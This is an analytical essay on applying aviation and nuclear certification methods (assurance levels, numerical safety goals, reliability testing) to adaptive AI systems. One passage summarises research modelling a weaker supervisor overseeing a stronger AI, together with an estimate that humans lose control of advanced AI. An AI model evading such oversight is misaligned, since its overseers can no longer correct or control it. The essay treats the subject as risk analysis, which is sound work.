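# Applying aviation and nuclear safety regulation to systems that learn

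## What aviation and nuclear regulators require, and what makes a system adaptive

Safety-critical regulation allows a product or plant to operate only after its maker has shown an independent authority that it is safe enough. The rules for civil aviation and nuclear power are among the strictest. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) have corresponding roles in Europe. Because the applicant bears the burden of proof, a regulator can keep a design out of service without showing that it is dangerous.

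These authorities developed their methods for machines that engineers design part by part. In machine learning, developers instead choose a general mathematical form, often a neural network, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows, and some systems keep changing after delivery. Regulators have not settled how to approve machine-learning software. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence.

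### Approving an aircraft system

The maker of a new airliner applies for a type certificate, which is the regulator's finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules. In the United States, Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations governs the procedure and Part 25 contains the standards for large transport aircraft (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*).

When existing standards do not adequately cover a design feature, the FAA can set special conditions, which are extra rules written for that one design. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the agency has proposed such conditions for the E195-E2's automated takeoff system, which Embraer bills as the first for commercial passenger jets. They cover the runway distance the aircraft needs, given that the speed at which it lifts its nose may vary. If similar cases keep coming,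 the FAA can add its answer to the general code. In June 2026 it proposed adding frequently used approvals to Part 25, according to *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026). The agency intends to treat artificial intelligence the same way. Under its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, staff and applicants agree on criteria project by project, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm, and general guidance follows from that experience.

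The technical work begins with a hazard assessment. Engineers list the ways a system could fail or mislead the crew, and class each of these "failure conditions" by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the main safety rule for aircraft systems, has five classes, from no safety effect up to catastrophic, which means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Conditions in the worse classes must be rarer, and a catastrophic one may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Whatever the calculated probabilities, designers must also assume that any single component can fail on any flight, and no such failure may be catastrophic.

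Probabilities of this sort suit parts that break. Software does not wear out, and it usually goes wrong because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, design or code. The FAA calls such a mistake an error, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Engineers can find the errors in a simple device by testing it exhaustively, but they cannot do this for a complex one, either because nobody can determine all the states that it and the systems around it might enter, or because there would be too many tests to run. The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how a team built the software in place of exhaustive testing. It calls this approach development assurance, meaning planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors.

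A component's assurance level determines how much of this work it needs. The level depends on the worst failure condition the component could contribute to, and it sets how many objectives the developers must meet under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| Assurance level | Worst failure condition | Effect | DO-178C objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker |
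|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, well within the crew's ability | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | 0 | 0 |

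Moving from level D to level C more than doubles the number of objectives. The total barely changes from B to A, but the number of independent checks rises from 18 to 30, so level A differs from B mainly in who does the checking. The pairing in the table applies to airliners. For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA suggests that level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control, because society accepts more risk there than in scheduled passenger service.

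DO-178C is a means of compliance, a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a rule is met, and is not itself law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it if the applicant satisfies every objective for the assigned level. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart, an applicant may propose another method if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it for the product in question. Much of the work under DO-178C goes into traceability, the documented links between each safety requirement and the design and tests that meet it. An auditor can start from any line of code and find the requirement it serves, or start from a requirement and find its tests.

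After certification, the manufacturer must still monitor the aircraft in service and correct faults that come to light, and the FAA can order corrections. Software approval applies only to a particular version, so if a developer wants to modify approved software, the FAA expects an analysis of what the change affects and which checks the developer must repeat, called a change impact analysis.

### Approving a reactor protection system

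A reactor protection system shuts a nuclear reactor down when a measurement crosses a set limit. Sensors measure quantities such as reactor power, coolant flow and pressure, commonly through four independent channels. If any two channels read beyond the limit, the system triggers a shutdown. In a pressurised water reactor, it cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core under gravity. A power cut also releases the rods and shuts the reactor down.

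*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), uses this nuclear safety system as its example of automation. The paper defines automation as action on a specific task according to predetermined rules, and autonomy as the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. By that definition the system has no autonomy, as its designers intended.

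Under the traditional American route, a company obtains a construction permit from the NRC and later an operating licence. Its application contains a safety analysis, in which engineers calculate how the plant would behave in a set of postulated accidents, find the conditions that would damage the fuel, and set the trip limits short of those conditions with a margin. The quality assurance requirements are in Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations (usually cited as 10 CFR 50 Appendix B). It has eighteen criteria, including design control, purchasing, testing, records, corrective action and audits. Someone other than the original designer must verify the design, much as in DO-178C. For the software in digital protection systems, engineers use standards such as IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2.

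Britain achieves a similar result but relies more on argument than on prescription. The operator of a nuclear site holds a licence with standard conditions and must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use. ONR's specialists assess the argument against published principles. A British operator has more freedom than an American one to choose its methods, but must justify them more fully. In both countries, inspection continues for as long as the plant runs. The NRC stations resident inspectors at operating power plants, and British operators also carry out a full periodic safety review, normally every ten years.

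Nuclear regulators are less likely than aviation regulators to accept each other's approvals. The FAA and EASA have aligned their texts on DO-178C as far as practicable, but the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn in a paper that when one of them accepts an AI system in a given situation, the others will not necessarily accept a similar use. The three regulators also grade AI on two scales, the seriousness of a failure and the system's autonomy, whereas aviation's assurance levels use only one. Autonomy matters because a person may have no time to check an output before the plant acts on it.

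Seriousness can be hard to judge from a component's place in the plant. In the regulators' example, an operator uses AI to decide which turbine maintenance jobs it can drop. The tool has no safety function, but with less maintenance the turbine may trip more often for no good reason. Each trip may shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than it should.

### The common elements, and what they take for granted

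Aviation and nuclear regulation differ in law and style, but both have codified standards, measurable safety goals and engineering processes that leave records. A safety goal is a stated limit on risk, usually the probability of a given harm per hour or per year. These elements depend on one another, so an applicant who lacks one cannot easily make up for it with more of another. In aviation, for example, the hazard classification determines both the goal for a failure condition and the assurance level of the software. The assurance level determines which of the standard's objectives apply, and the records allow an outsider to confirm that the developers met them.

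All of this assumes a fixed design. Tests and analyses are evidence about one version of a product, and a change impact analysis makes sense only if an engineer can tell what has changed.

Regulators also require a system to perform its intended function, which assumes that somebody can state what that function is. For a reactor trip, somebody can state it in one sentence, such as "if the pressure exceeds this value, drop the rods." Nobody can write the complete rule for recognising a runway in a camera image, which is a large part of the reason developers turn to machine learning.

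The applicant must also declare the environment in which the system will operate. Aircraft equipment has to work across the whole normal operating envelope in the flight manual, and in the turbulence, lightning, precipitation and radio interference that the aircraft can reasonably be expected to encounter. The FAA limits the severity of these outside conditions to what certification standards and precedent have established. The declared range of conditions is the system's operating domain. Engineers have decades of data on lightning, but no comparable table of everything that can make a runway look unusual in a camera image, such as worn paint, low sun or a dirty lens.

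The remaining assumption is that the designer can explain every part. The FAA states this assumption in its roadmap and concedes that such explanations do not readily extend to AI, since the individual numbers in a trained network do not correspond to requirements. The assumption was always somewhat idealised, as the same roadmap describes modern aircraft as far too complex for any one person to read and recall the whole design. In practice, "the designer" is a large team with good records, which can substitute for one person's knowledge because each part has an author who had a reason for it.

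The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, a plan for joint work with NASA, contains an earlier list of the gaps. According to the plan, current practice requires complete traceability, repeatable and deterministic results, and thorough testing over typical ranges of input, but has no provisions for training data. Repeatable results are hard to get from systems that keep learning or that draw their outputs partly at random. But a trained network whose parameters no longer change can be as deterministic as any other program, and the later roadmap treats fixed models this way.

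The FAA expects its existing rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for models that stay fixed in service, because those rules require a result (the system does its job, and its failures stay within acceptable limits) rather than a particular technique. But it finds its guidance on how to show that result for software and complex electronics inadequate. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says more bluntly that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Nuclear regulators are in much the same position. Their standards predate AI, and developers have to work out which parts apply and what to do about the gaps.

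### Four ways in which a system can be adaptive

People call a system adaptive for quite different reasons, and the differences decide which assumptions fail.

The mildest case is a frozen model, which adapts only during training in the developer's laboratory and whose parameters do not change after approval. The FAA counts ACAS X, the newer generation of airborne collision-avoidance equipment, as an early relative because its developers replaced hand-built scenarios with weighted risk models derived by machine learning. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a research report, describes a harder example, a learned system for lining an aircraft up with the runway, assured to level A. A frozen model has a fixed design, but its designers have more difficulty knowing its function, declaring its environment and, above all, explaining it.

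Instead of keeping a model frozen, a manufacturer can also update it periodically by recording data in service, retraining the model on the ground and sending out a new version. The design is fixed between updates, but the aircraft may carry a dozen designs over a few years. The FAA requires fresh assurance for each version, so the time that assurance takes limits how often the manufacturer can update. The agency also sees an advantage in this approach, because the in-service data quickly reveal where the model falls short and how urgent a correction is. It is hard to define a small change, because retraining may shift every parameter in the network a little, whereas a programmer who alters one function can point to the lines that stayed the same.

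A system that learns in operation changes its own behaviour from experience while in use. A flight controller might revise its model of the aircraft after damage to a wing and fly differently from then on. If every aircraft in a fleet of two hundred learns from its own flights, the fleet may soon have two hundred different designs, none of which an engineer has tested in its current form.

In the remaining case, which can be called "adaptation through context", the system's behaviour changes while its parameters stay fixed. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots and software agents, are the obvious example. Their behaviour can change when an operator rewrites the standing instructions or connects the model to a new tool, when the system saves notes from one task and retrieves them in the next, or when users find a purpose for it that the developer never considered. A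 check of the parameters would show no change since approval, even if the system had started doing new things.

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in the operating environment, from "learning AI", which keeps changing there. Learned AI may still be updated with new versions from time to time. The agency avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think they refer to an internet connection. It makes the distinction because engineers can examine learned AI before use, as part of ordinary design approval, but cannot qualify each version of learning AI. They must instead assure the learning process itself or build safety checks into the system's operation. Learning AI might learn something false, or something true only in the place where it learned it, and so lose the safety its makers originally demonstrated. The FAA gives learning AI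 lower priority and regards it as a subject for research. The nuclear regulators similarly distinguish models that remain static from models that evolve continuously with new data.

The line between learned and learning AI is in the right place for a component inside an aircraft, but it works less well for adaptation through context. A language model with fixed parameters is learned AI under the wording of the definition. It looks more like learning AI given the reason behind the definition, because the designer no longer controls what the system does and nobody can examine each configuration before use.

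Adaptation through context is a problem for approval to the extent that the developer cannot bound the context. Memory and instructions are inputs, and every program behaves differently when its inputs differ. An autopilot follows a new route when the pilot enters one, and nobody calls it adaptive. The FAA's software guidance also covers borderline cases, such as programs that users may modify and configuration data, which are files that change how a program behaves without changing its code. Under DO-178C, a developer must verify such a file together with the program, or else test the program over the full range of values that the file could contain. Engineers can put bounds on a route or a configuration file because it has a format. Free text has no such range to test over, and neither does a toolset that somebody else can extend.

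Each adaptive system discussed so far has been a single product. A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another, so that the whole does things no part was designed to do. Road traffic is an example. A navigation app sends thousands of drivers around a jam, the side streets fill up, the app sends later drivers elsewhere, and commuters begin to leave home earlier. Nobody designed the resulting congestion, and it can occur even if every car has passed inspection.

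Type certificates and reactor licences depend on standards, goals and traces. To different degrees, these three elements assume a fixed design, a known function, a declared environment and a designer who can explain the system. A frozen model undermines some of these assumptions, and a model that learns in operation undermines all of them. Which of the three elements still works for each kind of adaptation?

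## Setting a numerical safety goal

A learned component in an aircraft or a reactor has to fit within the safety goals that already apply there, and since 2024 researchers have proposed similar goals for advanced AI in general. The existing numbers are less scientific than they look, because regulators reached them through rough estimates and round figures. Aviation regulators have kept theirs because the results in service were acceptable.

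### One in a billion flight hours

The aviation limit dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that a severe accident happened about once per million flight hours, and that design faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours, according to the history appended to the FAA's system safety guidance.

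To check a design against that total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

1 in 1,000,000 hours × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 hours

In an older European version of the FAA's guidance, regulators said openly that they had assumed the figure of a hundred "arbitrarily".

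Accounts also differ on the starting point. In the European version, the target only requires new aircraft to be no worse than existing ones. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives a rate of about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, which would make the same target a fourfold improvement. *Regulatory Article 1230*, a British military rule, treats one crash from technical causes in ten million hours as the historical rate. All three then assume about a hundred failure conditions.

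The limits are looser for less severe failure conditions. A hazardous condition may occur at most about once in ten million flight hours and a major one about once in 100,000, while minor conditions need no calculation. The FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit for the two most severe classes, because calculations of such rare events are uncertain.

The agency does not treat these figures as targets for the accident rate, because each limit applies to a single failure condition. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years will accumulate 75 million hours. One failure condition at the limit has about a 7% chance of occurring in that fleet. This fits the FAA's description of "extremely improbable" as an event that nobody expects in the whole life of an aircraft type. But a hundred such conditions would produce seven or eight catastrophes.

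Meeting the numerical goal is also not enough for approval. An applicant cannot use a calculation to dismiss a failure that experience shows can happen, and the ban on catastrophic single failures applies however unlikely the failure is calculated to be. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with this combination of numbers and judgement have proved acceptably safe. That record supports the method better than the original derivation does, but it comes from conventionally designed systems.

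### Risk to a reactor's neighbours

In 1986 the NRC adopted a policy that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks people face. It expressed this in two "quantitative health objectives". For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At the American death rates of the time, these limits came to about one in two million a year for prompt death and one in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer.

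Deaths from a reactor accident are hard to calculate because they depend on the weather, the evacuation and the number of people nearby. The NRC therefore uses surrogates, which are limits on how often certain events inside the plant should occur. Damage to the reactor core should occur no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 years.

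The NRC's staff connected the surrogates to the health objectives in a 2007 feasibility study. They put the chance that a large early release would kill a given neighbour at about 3%. Multiplying this by the yearly chance of such a release, one in 100,000, gives a yearly risk of three in ten million, which is below the limit of five in ten million. White's *Risk Metrics* works through the derivations to show their significant conservatisms and assumptions.

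Britain uses a range instead of a single limit. The Health and Safety Executive set it out in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, published in 1988 and revised in 1992. The most that a member of the public should have to bear from a large industrial plant is a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year, and a one-in-a-million chance is broadly acceptable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation applies both figures to the risk that accidents at a site pose to any one person outside it. For accidents that would kill a hundred people or more, its upper level is one in 100,000 a year and its objective is one in ten million a year.

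The operator must also reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, even after meeting the upper figure. It has to adopt a further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. If a simpler device would do the same task as a learned component more safely at reasonable cost, the operator should use the simpler device. But the duty can also favour AI. In an example from the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, an AI system takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed chamber for handling radioactive material. The risk that the system damages the chamber may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid.

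The NRC has recently moved away from fixed numbers for overall risk. Its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), usually called Part 53, appeared on 30 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April. Applicants can choose it instead of the older licensing rules, which the NRC wrote mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Core damage is an awkward measure for some newer designs, such as reactors whose fuel is already molten.

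Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) summarises Part 53's two main safety criteria. For design-basis accidents, the postulated accidents that a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle, the rule limits the dose at the edge of the site to 25 rem over two hours, about forty times what an average American receives in a year. For other sequences of events, applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics" that the NRC finds acceptable. These metrics measure the plant's risk as a whole, and the rule does not set values for them.

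Some commenters on the draft rule wanted the health objectives written into it, others wanted them dropped, and one asked for an "actual number set". The NRC (2026) rejected all these requests. It said that the 1986 objectives are one acceptable approach, that applicants may propose others, and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". In August the agency issued a draft guide for comment, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which describes approaches its staff would accept.

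This flexibility makes sense for a regulator that expects very different reactors. But as another commenter pointed out, the rule does not address how to tell whether one reactor is safer than another. If each applicant proposes its own measure, outsiders will find it harder to compare reactors.

### What a goal needs in order to mean anything

A target of "one in a billion" is meaningful only if the harm is defined. In aviation, that harm is a catastrophic failure condition. The NRC counts prompt deaths and cancers separately because they occur at different times and distances.

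A goal also needs a unit of exposure. Flight hours suit aircraft and years of operation suit reactors, but no unit is obvious for a chatbot. If a model answers a billion questions a day and one answer in a billion causes a death, it meets a limit that sounds similar to aviation's but causes an average of one death a day. The same model could look safer per question if its users asked more trivial questions. A yearly limit for the whole service would avoid these problems, but would become harder to meet as the service grew.

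The list of hazards has to be complete, or nearly so. Dividing the aviation allowance by a hundred works only if there are about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and engineers have found them. If there are three hundred, the total risk can be three times as high even if each condition meets its limit. A missing hazard is worse, because the calculated total leaves it out however likely it is. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactor cores melted after a tsunami exceeded the height the plant's defences allowed for. With the cores at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, that makes five in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 4,000, compared with the American surrogate of one in 10,000.

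Finally, somebody must be able to estimate the probability of failure. For equipment, engineers take the failure rates of parts from tests and service records and combine them in a diagram of the ways the whole could fail. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, provided the failures are independent. A shared power supply or design mistake would invalidate that figure, so the FAA requires a separate analysis of common causes. Common causes are a serious problem for AI because developers can copy a model exactly. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that AI systems installed at several reactors may all fail from the same cause.

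### Why software has no failure probability

Aviation regulators assign no failure probability to software at any level, so even level A software is not required to fail less than once in a billion hours. They decided long ago that nobody could feasibly assess "the number or kinds of software errors, if any, that may remain" after development and testing, in the words of the older European version of the FAA's guidance. DO-178C also cautions engineers against converting an assurance level into a failure rate.

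Suppose two altimeters feed a computer that warns the crew about high ground. Engineers can find a failure rate for each altimeter and for the computer's circuits, and combine these rates. The program instead receives an assurance level. Its developers do the work that level requires, and engineers then calculate as if the program were correct. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore a limit on what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" hazards.

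The FAA treats other causes that it cannot quantify in similar ways. It considers calculating the probability of crew error infeasible, so specialists check that pilots will recognise a failure and can respond without excessive workload. The analysis then assumes that they respond correctly. The FAA also exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rules, because too many events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to assign probabilities to them. It asks instead for particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

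Nuclear engineers sometimes assign a failure probability to software, but mainly to limit the reliability they may claim for it. The international standard IEC 61226 suggests a limit of about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single system containing software of the highest quality. The figure reflects caution about unknown errors and is not a measurement of any program.

In the most quoted statement on AI in nuclear plants, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They concluded that it is difficult to trust such a component to perform a function with any level of integrity, and that the assurance may have to come from the system around it. Much of this would also apply to conventional software, which regulators have approved for decades without a failure probability.

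In one respect, a learned component is easier to measure than a conventional program. Developers expect an image-recognition model to make some mistakes and can count them on a set of test images. But the error rate holds only for conditions like those in the test set. Errors also tend to occur together. If glare off a wet runway makes a model misread one video frame, it will probably misread the next fifty, so a thousand consecutive frames provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Demonstrating failure rates as low as aviation's by testing alone would take an enormous amount of data. The regulators' statement is therefore fair for rare and dangerous failures, but too sweeping if it means that nobody can measure anything about an AI component.

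The greater difficulty is that assurance levels, the usual substitute for a numerical failure rate, are weaker for learned models. They work for conventional software because people can compare the code with its requirements and find the mistakes. The FAA intends to keep assurance levels as a starting point for learned AI, but expects to need new methods for the work each level requires. Engineers also normally list the ways a component could fail and trace the effects of each. The FAA warns that anomalous behaviour in a learned model may not even be identifiable, so engineers may be missing hazards as well as their probabilities.

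### Proposed numbers for advanced AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They have mostly used capability thresholds, though they could have used estimates of risk. Under a capability threshold, stronger safeguards apply once a model can do a specified thing, such as help somebody with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

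Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because a capability matters only for the harm it might lead to. Their example, which leaves both amounts open, is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

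Lawmakers and companies have put figures on the harm more readily than on its probability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers "foreseeable and material" risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify how probable such a risk must be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the bar for severe harm much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These thresholds resemble aviation's severity classes, but without the limits on probability that aviation attaches to them.

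The Forecasting Research Institute tried to supply the missing probabilities by surveying biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if a set of safeguards was also in place. Most of the experts did not expect that capability before 2030, but further testing suggested that models had probably reached it by April 2025.

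The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk. ONR's upper level for an accident that kills a hundred people or more is one in 100,000 a year, about 1,200 times smaller. The comparison is loose because the first figure covers the whole world and the second covers a single nuclear site. But even if the experts overstated the increase a hundredfold, it would still exceed the nuclear level, and the event would kill many times more people.

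Other groups build the estimate from smaller parts. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each model breaks an attack into steps. Experts, and language models simulating experts, estimate how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. A computer then draws values from these estimates many thousands of times to produce a range of outcomes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) borrows more directly from nuclear engineering. Assessors trace pathways from a system's capabilities to harm in society, and assign each one a likelihood band and a severity band.

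The physicist Max Tegmark has asked companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a highly advanced AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who reportedly would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three co-authors modelled supervision of a stronger AI by a weaker one as a game between players of unequal skill. When the gap in skill was large, the supervisor won between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant is about 90%. The games, such as a debate or the party game Mafia, are simple, and using their results to estimate the probability of losing control of a real system requires a great deal of judgement.

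Compton's figure of three in a million is a cautionary example of false precision. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, wrote in 1976 that there had never been such a probability. The calculations had shown that the atmosphere could not ignite, and the figure apparently came from a conversation years later.

Critics of numerical thresholds have stronger evidence than this anecdote. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Whether AI met a 1% limit would have depended on which group the regulator asked. Unlike mechanical wear, AI misuse also involves people who look for whatever the assessors missed.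 And once a regulatory decision depends on a number, applicants have a reason to design around it. The draft of Part 53 would have required NRC approval for plant changes that reduced certain safety margins by 25%. A commenter warned that designers might adjust the margins they claimed to avoid the threshold. The NRC agreed that a specific figure could cause problems in practice and moved the matter to guidance.

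The argument for numbers is that anyone who releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not they state it. An explicit estimate lets others see which assumption produced the answer, and whether a proposed safeguard reduces the risk by 10% or 90%. It also makes disagreement more useful, because two experts who differ on how many people would attempt a biological attack can look for evidence on that question, which they can't do if both have only called the risk "moderate".

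Nuclear engineers had much the same dispute in the 1970s. In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, directed by Norman Rasmussen, which was the first full attempt to calculate the probability of reactor accidents. A review group found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, while regulators were concentrating on the rupture of large pipes. The criticism of its overall estimates was fair, but it ranked the dangers better than regulators did. Risk models for AI could likewise help rank dangers long before their overall estimates are good enough to decide whether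 a company may release a model.

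## Showing by testing that the goal is met

The most direct way to show that a product meets a numerical safety goal is to run it for a long time and count its failures. For goals as strict as aviation's, nobody can do this before the product enters service. In the early 1990s, researchers explained why this is so for ordinary software. Retraining makes the problem worse, because testing may have to start over with each new version of a model.

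### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If some rate would make a clean record of that length less than 5% likely, engineers can reject that rate with 95% confidence. The highest rate they cannot reject is the upper bound:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the engineers can therefore claim a failure rate of at most about 3 per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the test does not show that it is.

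Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. A single unit running day and night would need about 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours tested, and the fleet needs 158 years. These figures assume that the test conditions match those in service and that nobody changes the system in the meantime.

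### Repairs, redundancy and faster tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They then examined the usual suggestions for shortening the test.

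One suggestion is to repair each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve, a method called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli applied it to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would meet the goal after 23 repairs. But the common faults appear early and the rare ones remain, so the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

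Another suggestion is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A test of practical length cannot establish independence, because if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, even a test lasting a century will probably show no joint failure.

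Faster testing helps with systems that receive few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's goal requires 16 days of testing for a system with one input a month, but 1.14 million years for one with ten inputs a second, a typical rate for flight controls. A reactor protection system seldom has to act, so it is closer to the first case. To support the nuclear industry's usual software limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, testers need to run about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure. At a minute each, that takes about three weeks.

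Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a "prior" belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for a thousand hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another thousand without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, they would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing. Anyone who is that confident after a short test must have had most of that confidence before the test.

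A good development process might justify such a prior, and DO-178C relies on this kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical. If an observer starts with no opinion of a method, and the method then produces n successful products in n attempts, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. They also objected that aviation exempts software from numerical requirements. In their view, regulators asked for a very low failure probability and then accepted an "insufficient" method of certification.

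The safe service record of conventional aircraft software is a reasonable reply, but regulators had that record only after the aircraft had flown. It is also weak evidence for a prior about learned models.

### Adding up hours from different versions

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce a program's reliability. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining raises the same problem more severely, because it may alter every parameter.

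Consider a fleet that flies a million hours between monthly updates and never has a dangerous failure. The bound depends on how many versions the operator may count together:

| Hours counted | Failure-free hours | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One monthly version | 1 million | 3 in a million |
| One year of versions | 12 million | 2.5 in 10 million |
| Ten years of versions | 120 million | 2.5 in 100 million |
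| 250 years of versions | 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

If each version counts as a new system, the operator can never show a failure rate below about 3 in a million, however long the fleet flies. Pooling ten years of versions lowers this limit by a factor of 120.

The pooled figure bounds the average failure rate of all the versions, weighted by the hours each one flew. The version now in service could be much worse than average. A clean ten-year record is compatible with 119 perfect versions and one that fails three times in a million hours.

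The pooled bound applies to the current version if the failure rate has never risen from one version to the next, because the current version's rate is then no higher than the average. The conditions of use must also have stayed much the same, because a new route or airport could raise the failure rate of an unchanged model.

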